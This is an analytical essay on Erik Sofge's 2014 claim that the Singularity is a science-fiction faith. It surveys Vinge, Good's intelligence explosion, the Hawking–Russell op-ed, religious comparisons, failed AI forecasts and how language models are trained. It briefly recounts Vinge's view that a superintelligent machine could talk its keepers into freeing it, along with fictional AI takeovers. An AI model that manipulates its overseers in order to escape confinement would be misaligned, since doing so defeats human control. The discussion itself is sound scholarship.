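# Erik Sofge's "The End Is A.I.": the Singularity as science fiction's faith

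## The essay, the Singularity and the spring of 2014

The journalist Erik Sofge wrote the essay *The End Is A.I.* for the American magazine Popular Science in May 2014. He argues that the Singularity, the predicted point at which machines overtake human intelligence and humans lose control of progress, is a belief system built out of science fiction and should not be mistaken for a forecast. He says its believers have no evidence of a coming explosion in machine intelligence and cover the gap with hand-waving, his term for a story or theory that skips over how its key technical leap happens. He accepts that machine sentience may be possible but objects to people treating it as certain and close.

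The idea of the Singularity already had a long history in mathematics and fiction, and a Hollywood film had put it in the newspapers that spring.

### Vinge's Singularity and Good's explosion

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, gave the Singularity its present meaning. In March 1993 he wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, a change he compared to the rise of human life on Earth. He defined the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The definition combines a claim about causes, that something more intelligent than people drives progress from then on, with a claim about knowledge, that human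 forecasts stop working.

He expected such a sharp break because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, where every trial happens in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran its trials much faster still would outpace humans roughly as much as humans outpace other animals.

Vinge listed four routes to such a mind. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. The links between people and computers might grow so intimate that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. The first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, as Vinge said himself, so a stall in hardware would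 hold up all three. This weakens his argument that the number of routes is a further reason for confidence. He also based his dates, somewhere between 2005 and 2030, mainly on the hardware trend.

Vinge spent a good part of the paper on networks and interfaces, which he called "intelligence amplification". He thought this was very likely much easier than pure AI, since the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. His suggestions included letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments and treating the Internet as a combined human and machine tool, which he thought might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. Sofge briefly mentions hive minds and the Internet waking up, but he aims nearly all his objections at the idea of somebody building a thinking machine.

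The word "singularity" was older than Vinge's paper. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge quoted the passage but remarked that von Neumann appeared to have ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge the superhuman intellect was the essence of the matter, and for that part he drew on the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 had described what he called an "intelligence explosion". Good's reasoning runs as follows:

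1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the runaway would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

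The third step is fairly safe if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, since a better designer ought to make something better than they did. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which requires each redesign to improve the machine enough to sustain the next. Suppose the first redesign brings a gain *g*, and each later one brings *r* times the gain before it. If *r* is less than 1, the gains shrink and their total never passes *g*/(1 − *r*). With *r* at one half, that limit is twice the first gain; with *r* at nine tenths, it is ten times the first gain, which might be enough to leave people behind. Intelligence climbs without limit only if *r* is 1 or more. In the passage that Vinge quoted, Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he offered no estimate of anything like *r*.

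The argument is also conditional, because it concerns what happens after someone builds the first ultraintelligent machine. Good thought this would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century. That prediction was wrong, but the five steps don't depend on it.

Vinge added alarm to Good's idea. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He did not think people could confine it, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to come up with helpful-sounding advice that happened to set it free. He thought built-in rules would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competition would favour the more dangerous models. He expected no government to stop the process, since a country that banned an advance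 in automation would merely let someone else have it first. The outcomes he considered included human extinction and a universe full of "benevolent gods". He illustrated the paper with science fiction stories and described what the world would look like if he was wrong.

The futurist and inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea with a non-fiction book, *The Singularity Is Near*, published in 2005 (Sofge gives 2006). Kurzweil projects existing technological trends through the arrival of superhuman intelligence and describes what follows, whereas Vinge held that such projections break down at that point. By 2014 Kurzweil was working at Google and had predicted that computers would match human intelligence in 2029. He had also co-founded Singularity University, a private institute in California. One of its lecturers, the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam, is Sofge's main source for the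 case against the theory.

### *Transcendence* and the op-ed

The film *Transcendence* opened in American cinemas on 18 April 2014. Johnny Depp plays Will Caster, the world's leading AI researcher. Anti-AI extremists shoot him, but before he dies his mind is uploaded to a quantum supercomputer, where it soon surpasses human abilities and threatens to take over the world. On Rotten Tomatoes, 19% of 226 critics' reviews were favourable, and the audience score was 37%. The film grossed about $103 million on a budget of at least $100 million.

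*Transcendence* was a bad film, but it started arguments about science. It had famous actors and a plot that more or less followed Vinge's forecast, and it came out when self-driving cars and talking phones were in the news. Atkinson (2014), reviewing it for the British film magazine *Sight & Sound*, credited it with a "topical inevitability". Journalists also sought comment from scientists, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) recalls that National Public Radio called him about the film while he was at a conference in Iceland. He had not seen it, so on a stopover in Boston he took a taxi from the airport to the nearest cinema showing it, where he saw a scene in which activists gun down a Berkeley professor of AI.

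On 19 April, the day after the film's American release, the Huffington Post published a review of it by Russell and three physicists: Stephen Hawking of Cambridge, and Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On 1 May the four published the piece in The Independent, a British newspaper, as *Stephen Hawking* (2014). Those are the opening words of a long headline that did not name the other three.

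They began by saying that the film makes it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", and that doing so could be the worst mistake in history. Unprecedented investment was helping AI advance quickly, and they argued that no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than those in a human brain. Machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design, as Good had recognised in 1965, and could eventually outsmart financial markets, manipulate human leaders and invent weapons that people cannot even understand. The short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, they wrote, and the long-term effects on whether anyone can. If an alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on, but they thought it was taking AI about that seriously.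 They complained that little serious research on the danger was being done outside four non-profit institutes, and asked what people could do now to improve the odds.

No law of physics forbids a machine cleverer than a brain, but that does not establish whether engineers can build one, or when. The authors give no date beyond the "few decades" of their alien story. They were asking only that somebody study the Singularity, and one can agree with that while thinking it improbable, so long as the chance is not negligible. Tegmark (2013), in *Life As We Know It*, a short piece for the website Edge, wrote that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a lifetime would make it reasonable to spend at least 1% of GDP on studying the issue. He did not derive the figure, and it is best read as a rule of thumb that even a small probability of an enormous event justifies substantial spending.

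Moss (2014) noted on the Cambridge philosophy faculty's website that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the four institutes they had praised. Tegmark had also just helped to found another of the four, the Future of Life Institute.

### Three essays on robot myths

Sofge was writing a three-part series for his Popular Science blog, Zero Moment, on the myths that science fiction had spread about robots: that they are strong, that they are smart and that they are evil. The Singularity essay was the second part.

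The first, *Robots Are Strong*, responded to readers who disputed Sofge's argument, made a week earlier, that a robotic car should sacrifice its owner if that would spare two strangers. Some said that the cars need only obey Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being. Others said that networked cars would never crash. Sofge traced both answers to fiction. Asimov wrote his laws as plot devices, with loopholes that make for good stories, and film robots such as Bishop, the android in *Aliens*, are highly competent because adventure films are meant to thrill. Sofge wrote that real robots do one or two things well and everything else badly or not at all. Google's driverless cars could not function without detailed laser maps of their roads, and the humanoids in a Pentagon robotics contest struggled with tasks that any able-bodied person would finish far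 sooner.

This is a strong essay because Sofge could compare fictional robots with working ones and point out the differences. The method works poorly for the Singularity, because in 2014 there was no superintelligence (an intellect that far surpasses humans in nearly every field) to compare with the stories.

*The End Is A.I.* was online by 28 May 2014, when Sofge, posting as malachiorion (2014), advertised it on the technology discussion site Slashdot in *The Singularity Is Sci-Fi's Faith-Based Initiative*. The next day Payne (2014) linked to it in *The Singularity*, a notice on the robotics site Robohub. Sofge's Slashdot summary is blunter than the essay. On whether machine sentience is inevitable, he wrote "Of course not." He said he wanted to show the Singularity's "inescapable sci-fi roots" rather than simply call it stupid, which cleverer people had already done. He argued that a science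 fiction writer had popularised the idea in a paper that cites science fiction stories, and that it makes sense only with a great deal of hand-waving. Only the last of these points bears directly on whether the forecast is true; the others concern its origins. One Slashdot commenter remembered explaining the Singularity to the veteran science fiction author Frederik Pohl at a 1997 convention where Vinge was guest of honour. According to the commenter, Pohl rolled his eyes and called it a load of crap.

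The last essay, *Robots Are Evil*, appeared before 10 June. In it, Sofge traces the killer robot from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* to Skynet, the defence network that turns on humanity in *The Terminator*. He reads Čapek's play as an allegory of class war, with the robots as the workers. The roboticist and novelist Daniel H. Wilson tells him that a typical AI has a very limited set of inputs and outputs, and that AIs built for different jobs may have little in common. Sofge grants that nobody can "disprove someone else's version of the future".

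Sofge opens this essay with the op-ed, which he attributes to Hawking alone, calling him "the Nobel-winning physicist". Hawking never won a Nobel Prize. Wilczek won one in 2004, as the author note beneath the op-ed states. Leaving out Russell is the more serious mistake. Sofge concludes that science fiction can "trick even geniuses into embarrassing themselves". That is somewhat plausible for a physicist writing outside his field, but much less so for a leading AI researcher writing about his own.

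Sofge also says that Hawking wrote the piece because of *Transcendence*. He is right about the occasion, since Russell himself calls it a review of the film, but the argument predates the film's release. The line Sofge quotes as Hawking's, that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last, comes from a talk Russell gave at a London art gallery in November 2013. The points about the arrangement of particles, Good's self-improving machines and outsmarted financial markets appear in a piece Tegmark wrote for Edge that year.

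## The argument from science fiction and faith

Sofge never lists his premises in the Popular Science essay, which moves quickly between film criticism and argument. Set out in order, they come to this:

1. A science fiction writer proposed the Singularity.
2. His paper on it uses science fiction stories as illustrations.
3. People who write stories about thinking machines never show how the machines come to think.
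4. The theory of the Singularity has the same gap, and no evidence makes up for it.
5. Believing in an event without evidence, or any account of how it would happen, is faith.
6. Belief in the Singularity is therefore faith.

The conclusion follows from the fourth and fifth lines alone. Sofge's remarks about fiction instead explain why believers don't notice the gap, since readers of science fiction are used to it.

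### Machines that wake up offstage

Sofge says science fiction writers have "a strange habit of leaving the room" when a machine becomes sentient. His first example is Vinge's own 1981 novella *True Names*, whose villain is a program called the Mailman. By Sofge's account, Vinge spends pages on the final battle, in which the Mailman and a few hackers take over the world's computers and crash its markets, but only a few paragraphs on where the Mailman came from. The National Security Agency had written it about a decade earlier as an unthinking security program to sit in a network and gather data. The government ended the project but left behind some code, which grew with the networks. Vinge doesn't explain why more data and computing power would produce a mind rather than a larger security program.

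In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer starts exchanging information with its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and within minutes the two merge into one all-knowing entity. Sofge complains that neither the characters nor the audience learn what the machines told each other. He treats their meeting as the birth of true AI, but Colossus is already acting independently before the merger, when it finds and hails Guardian on its own initiative. The film still leaves a gap, but it comes earlier in the story, because we don't learn how a computer that Charles Forbin built to control missiles came to have plans of its own.

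*The Terminator* (1984) offers even less explanation. Viewers learn only that Skynet "got smart". The 1991 sequel adds that it became self-aware roughly 25 days after someone turned it on, but doesn't explain how.

This is a fair criticism of the stories, but it is weak evidence about machines. Novelists can't be expected to know how to build a mind, so they would skip the scene that explains it whether or not machine minds were possible. The omission matters only if someone who claims to be forecasting makes it too.

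### Vinge's thirty sources

There are signs that Vinge did. In his 1993 paper he wrote that the event that sets off the Singularity would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", and imagined one of them protesting that all the earlier models had been catatonic and that the team was just tweaking some parameters. This is close to the Mailman's birth, an accident nobody can explain, but set in a laboratory instead of a spy agency. Vinge also cites Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" when he says the great changes might take only hours, and Sofge compares him to a prophet citing scripture.

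The comparison would be apt if Vinge had offered Bear's story as proof, but he says only, in brackets, that Bear "paints a picture" of changes that fast. Nine of the thirty sources he lists are fiction, two of them his own, and he uses them all in much the same way. He cites some to show that other writers had the idea early. He borrows a law against thinking machines from Frank Herbert's *Dune*, then argues that it could not work in practice. From a Larry Niven story he takes a chilling picture of an immortal mind that has begun to repeat itself. He never says that a story makes superhuman machines more likely.

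Vinge also cites *True Names* for the idea, which he calls far-fetched, that a human-level mind might run on underpowered hardware if it thought very slowly. The story's Mailman, with its day-long pauses, fits that description.

Most of Vinge's other sources are works of science or philosophy, including books and papers by Roger Penrose and John Searle, two well-known critics of the idea that a computer could have a mind. Vinge cited *Mind Children*, a non-fiction book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, for the hardware trend behind his dates. Good's argument about self-improving machines appeared in a technical series, *Advances in Computers*. So the claim that a science fiction writer proposed the theory is about half true. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, point out that Good also advised his readers to take science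 fiction seriously, which Sofge could have used to support his case.

Sofge does not mention that Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. Participants at an August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation workshop on how to build a machine that thinks had disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the hardware might be ten billion times too weak. Vinge wrote that if this last group, Penrose or Searle was right, there might never be a Singularity. People would own some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up", and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers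 would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

This is a real test, with a rough date and a stated cause, and it is hard to square with the charge of blind faith. But the test is lopsided, because a levelling-off in hardware would have counted heavily against Vinge, while continued growth would show only that hardware was getting better. He knew that hardware was not enough. He expected the software to involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", and therefore thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. He wrote almost nothing about what the software would be. He is similarly brief about the step from human-level to superhuman machines, writing that if people can build the first, there is "little doubt" that they can build the second shortly afterwards.

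Sofge is therefore right that there is a gap between powerful hardware and a working mind, and Vinge's evidence covers only the hardware. Whether this makes Vinge's belief a faith depends on how much a forecaster has to explain. Sailors used tide tables long before Newton explained the tides, and nobody would call that faith. But those tables recorded the tides themselves, whereas Vinge had to assume that intelligence would follow from growth in computing power. That would justify taking the possibility seriously, but hardly his confidence about the dates. Sofge himself says breakthroughs can't be ruled out in advance, so he and Vinge really disagree about how confident anyone should be.

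### Fictional origins

Sofge argues at length that the Singularity came out of science fiction and that it resembles a religion. He does not go on to make the separate claim that it is false, since he allows that machine sentience may be possible. But a reader who has just heard the theory called "the rapture for nerds" could easily miss this concession.

An idea's fictional origin cannot show that it is false. What engineers can build depends on physics and their own skill, not on who thought of the machine first. Engineers have taken plenty of ideas from novels. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of speculation about AI, names Arthur C. Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Ursula K. Le Guin among the writers who inspired generations of scientists. Grba complains that fiction makes certain ideas attractive regardless of whether they are valid. That is a reason to check such ideas,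 some of which will turn out to be valid.

Fiction can still distort judgement. The best-known warning about this among AI-risk writers comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has argued since the early 2000s that superintelligence could be catastrophic, and whom Sofge might have been expected to attack. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complained that when the subject of advanced AI came up, people responded more than half the time by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. His essay predates Sofge's by seven years and makes the same point, that a story is not evidence about the future.

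His main reason is that storytellers cannot express uncertainty. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%, but a novelist has to pick one and fill it with detail, and each added detail makes the whole less probable. Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities still open. If the future in *The Matrix* is a "100-bit proposition", it is one of 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely futures. It takes 98 bits of evidence to cut those down to four, at which point it is worth asking whether *The Matrix* is the right one, and somebody who starts with the film has skipped gathering those 98 bits.

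Yudkowsky admits to breaking the rule himself. During a discussion of the intelligence explosion, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, an advanced but not very powerful character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, as a sign that Vinge expected little from linking brains to computers. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a man who did not exist. He concluded that anyone could learn at most a little about Vinge's opinions from Tunç.

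By this standard, Sofge can use the Mailman as a clue to how Vinge thought, and the remark about tweaking parameters suggests it is a good one, but he cannot draw any conclusion about real machines from Skynet's unexplained awakening. Yudkowsky noticed that a discussion that begins by refuting *The Terminator* has already let scriptwriters choose the question, and Sofge's essay begins in much that way. Someone who doubts machine intelligence because films make it look silly is relying on fiction as much as someone whom films have persuaded to believe in it.

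### The rapture for nerds

Many evangelical Christians believe that God will take the faithful up to heaven in an event called the Rapture. The joke that the Singularity is "the Rapture for nerds" predates Sofge and also comes from science fiction. A character makes it in *The Cassini Division*, a 1998 novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod. The virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier wrote in 2010 that books on the Singularity were as common in computer science departments as Rapture images in evangelical bookstores.

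Lanier's line appears in the work of Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who had studied the likeness in detail before Sofge wrote. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes a set of beliefs that he finds mainly in the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil. In his account, both men divide the world into valuable minds and inferior bodies, and feel alienated because bodies learn slowly and die. They expect a transcendent world of machine intelligence to arrive very soon, and people to enter it by uploading their minds. Geraci matches these beliefs with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, in which God is about to defeat evil and give the faithful glorified bodies in a purified kingdom. Moravec and Kurzweil also promise to resurrect the dead, as detailed simulations.

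Geraci also tried to find out how far the ideas had spread. In a survey he promoted through robotics websites, 30% of robot enthusiasts had read at least one of these books. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed the claims before. He also notes that a 2010 article in *Popular Science*, which later published Sofge, rejected the idea that students at Singularity University were "cultish" and called them "stunningly sane".

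Geraci's comparison is much more careful than a joke about nerds, and his conclusion is more modest. He says the promises matter because they shape funding and public debate, "whether or not they are plausible", but he does not use the comparison to argue that they are false.

The likeness is also closer for some writers than for others. It fits Kurzweil well, since he has called the work a spiritual quest. It fits Vinge less well, and Geraci and Robinson list him only as a side contributor. He calls the change inevitable if it is possible, and he ends his paper with a quotation about God. But he lists human extinction among the possible outcomes, doubts that an immortal mind would stay the same person, and says he would be more comfortable a thousand years away from these events. It fits AI-risk writers even less, since they are trying to prevent a disaster, while most religious believers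 look forward to the kingdom.

At least one person, the engineer Anthony Levandowski, took the comparison literally and founded a church devoted to an AI god. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he closed it in February 2021 and announced a revival in November 2023, when he said a "couple thousand people" were joining him.

In a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski made the religious charge more fully than Sofge had. He published the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). He called belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0". Its followers, he said, imagine building a God rather than starting out believing in one, which lets committed atheists enjoy the comforts of faith. In his account, the machine is all-knowing and all-powerful, and either benevolent or the Devil, while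 the believers feel great urgency and need money. He counted four ways superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal.

Cegłowski, unlike Sofge, explained why such a resemblance should count. He distinguished between an inside view, in which people weigh an argument on its merits, and an outside view, in which they consider who is making it and how. If people in robes come to the door and argue that a UFO is on its way, their host may find the argument convincing but still conclude from the outside view that they are a cult. Cegłowski raised objections of both kinds, and thought the outside view should make people hesitate even if they could not refute the arguments.

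In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had helped to found, published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. MIRI grants that an idea's strangeness is a reason for suspicion, but holds that strangeness should count for less once one has heard the arguments. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and only examining "the arguments and the results" shows which can do it. Someone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many others had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost. MIRI's deeper objection is that the outside view works equally well against cranks and against people who are right about something unusual.

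The religious appeal of an idea doesn't affect the strength of arguments for it, such as I. J. Good's conditional argument, but it does affect how much anyone should infer from the fact that clever people believe it. Suppose, for illustration, that an idea has a 10% chance of being true. If clever people were nine times as likely to become fervent about it if it were true as if it were false, their fervour would raise the chance to 50%. But an idea that promises immortality will attract followers whether or not it is true. If their fervour is only 1.1 times as likely when the idea is true, the chance rises to about 11%. The religious comparison can therefore remove most of the evidential weight of other people's enthusiasm. To push the chance below 10%, a critic has to show something more, such as that the forecasters reached their view in the same way as the failed prophets did.

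MIRI had the better logic in this exchange, but its comparison with medicine is awkward because medicine has cured people, and in 2017 nobody had comparable results about superintelligence. MIRI called the difficulty of testing such predictions "a huge problem". It did offer a small part of the missing mechanism. An AI that discovered a quicker way to do its own arithmetic could patch itself, restart and work better, which no human brain can do. This explains how a machine that is already a good programmer might improve itself, but not how anyone would build that machine. MIRI said people should study the problem because it was important, not because they were confident about dates, so Sofge's complaint about certainty hardly applies to its position.

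### From faith to power

Cegłowski's talk was still circulating in June 2026, when Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it. The post quotes his remark that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment" but omits the end of his sentence, "given our current technology". The omission matters because he was describing the technology of 2016, and researchers have since run many experiments on how advanced AI systems behave.

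Grba comes closest to Sofge's original complaint. He says Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world without explaining how it would become superintelligent. This overstates the case, since Bostrom discusses several ways superintelligence might arise, but the objection still holds to the extent that he doesn't provide a working design.

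Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, sets out a six-step pattern for stories about the end of the world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot fits predictions about AI into all six steps and concludes that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy" than as a sign of ancient anxieties. Unlike Geraci, Thelot explicitly moves from noting the resemblance to dismissing the warnings. One of Thelot's own examples of a secular rescue, scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, shows why this reasoning fails. Astronomers who had found a real asteroid on course for Earth would also fit the pattern, and a government would be foolish to ignore them for that reason.

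*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, by James O'Sullivan, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, departs furthest from Sofge's version of the argument. O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, also talks of prophets and says that early theorists of superintelligence wrote something like medieval theology. (He reads self-improving machines into von Neumann's remark about a singularity, which did not mention them.) But his main subject is who gains from the prophecy. Executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI warn that AI could end humanity while they race to build it, and O'Sullivan thinks the warnings help them attract investment and avoid democratic control. He argues that a forecast that always puts human-level AI five to twenty years away is useful to them because it is close enough to justify spending now and far enough off to postpone accountability.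 Meanwhile, he says, existing AI harms warehouse workers and content moderators.

In 2014 Sofge suggested that perhaps "no one in power cares about the Singularity" because they could see that it was science fiction. Eleven years later, O'Sullivan complains that people in power care about it far too much. His argument doesn't depend on the Singularity lacking a mechanism, and he says his proposals for democratic control do not depend on whether superintelligence arrives. Executives' interest in selling AI is a good reason to check what they say about it, but it can't explain why Good and Vinge said similar things decades before there was such a market. O'Sullivan also argues that the prophecy draws money and researchers into building general AI and away from the alternatives. This works against Sofge's case, because if O'Sullivan is right, belief in the machines makes them more likely to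 arrive, however much of that belief began as fiction.

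## The argument from failed forecasts and the limits of machines

Besides comparing the Singularity to a religion, Sofge gave four reasons to doubt that anyone would soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He argued that AI researchers had been terrible at predicting their own progress, that nobody understood the brain, that engineers were building systems specialised for single tasks, and that more computing power would not turn those systems into minds. Twelve years of AI development have since tested all four claims.

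### Missed deadlines

Sofge's Popular Science essay names Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, as the worst offenders. Simon, a future Nobel laureate in economics, made his predictions at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, in an address written with his colleague Allen Newell. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics would admire, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The list appears in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

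Sofge mentions only Simon's predictions about chess and psychology. The chess prediction came true thirty years later than Simon expected, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Sofge calls the psychology prediction "mystifying", but he misreports it as a claim that the field would be largely computerised. Simon meant that psychologists would write their theories as programs, which makes sense even though it turned out to be wrong.

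Sofge also quotes Simon as announcing in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, traced the line to 1960. He thinks the context softens the claim, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem solving. But this softens the claim less than Muehlhauser suggests, because people would have a comparative advantage in something even if machines could do everything better. It would still make sense to use the machines where their lead was largest. The qualification therefore doesn't weaken Simon's claim about what machines would be technically capable of, which proved false.

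The case against Minsky is much weaker. Sofge says that in 1970 Minsky put AGI three to eight years away. The estimate comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quotes Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in that time, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Darrach writes that he himself smiled nervously, like someone "taken in by a clever piece of science fiction", and then checked with other researchers, many of whom asked for 15 years.

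Minsky denied having said it. According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Darrach was an unreliable witness. He misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also described Shakey rolling down corridors, but according to one of the project's leaders, the team was changing computers and demonstrated nothing for him. Sofge could more safely have quoted what Minsky himself wrote in 1967, that within a generation people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

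Sofge could also have cited I. J. Good, who guessed in 1962 that his intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 Good had moved his forecast for the ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years.

Many computer scientists were less optimistic than these men. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, only 27% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. Sofge is also wrong that early optimism "drained AI research of funding for decades". American and British funders cut funding in the 1970s, but the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

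Sofge's account of the later forecasters needs correcting too. He writes that Vinge expected the Singularity by 2023, "or 2030 at the absolute latest". The 2023 date comes from the abstract of Vinge's paper, which predicted that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. No such intelligence had appeared by then. But in the text Vinge wrote that he would "be surprised" if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is much weaker than an absolute limit. Sofge also merges two of Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for computers that match human intelligence and 2045 for the Singularity itself.

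Sofge accuses believers of "willfully ignoring" the deadlines that had passed, but Vinge did not ignore them. In the paragraph that gives his dates, he credits the writer Charles Platt with pointing out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. He treats this as a complaint about vagueness and answers it by naming years, but he never explains why his forecast should do better than the earlier ones.

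Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. Of the 62 they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, which they call, much as Sofge does, a "Rapture of the Nerds". Most predictions did not fit this idea, since only 12 of 55 (22%) fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

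The paper's most striking finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced the error to a spreadsheet column that recorded how people had reached their predictions. Armstrong and Sotala had misread it as a record of who was an expert, so Kurzweil, Moravec and Good appeared in both groups. In Armstrong's corrected figures, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The tendency to predict AI within that range is therefore real, but it is strongest among the people keenest on AGI. Muehlhauser warns against reading much into such patterns, because about 70% of the individual forecasts he examined came from three groups of people.

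Someone who always says "about twenty years" tells us nothing about when AGI will arrive. That is a reason to ignore the date, but not to conclude that AGI is remote. Failed forecasts would support that conclusion only if they were consistently too early, as the famous ones of the 1960s were. More recent forecasts have instead underestimated progress. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, found that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that any AI date deserves far more uncertainty, which counts equally against Vinge's confidence and that of anyone who was sure in 2014 that AGI was not coming.

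### The route through the brain

Sofge argues that, with few exceptions, the path to superhuman machines runs through the brain, and that "anyone who claims to understand biological intelligence is a fool, or a liar". Believers could cite the Human Brain Project, which the European Union had begun funding in 2013, but Sofge called such projects admissions of humility.

Sofge was right about the Human Brain Project. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said it could simulate a human brain at the level of cells within a decade. In 2014 more than 150 scientists signed a letter protesting how he and his colleagues were running it, and the following February the board voted to disband the three-person committee in charge. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project ended in September 2023, after ten years and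 €607 million, without simulating the whole brain. It did produce detailed maps of about 200 brain regions and a model of part of the hippocampus with about five million neurons. The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) credits it with a new paradigm of digital neuroscience, but Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, said, "I don’t see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

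None of this held AI back, because AI researchers went another way. Today's leading systems grew out of large language models, which developers make roughly as follows:

1. They set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and give these random values.
2. The network reads a passage of text and predicts what comes next.
3. A training program nudges every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better.
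4. After a vast number of repetitions, the network can continue almost any text sensibly.
5. Developers train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer, or that a computer can check, such as a working program.

The units of such a network are crude models of neurons, so the method owes something to neuroscience. But people can use it without understanding the brain, or even the finished network, which researchers can still explain only in part. Sofge thought that people had to learn why human memory is so malleable, and why thought loops so freely around the brain, before they could make even "the first, primitive attempts" at AGI. Developers went ahead with those questions unanswered. Evolution had already produced intelligence through a process that involved no understanding, so Sofge was wrong to assume that a maker must understand intelligence to produce it.

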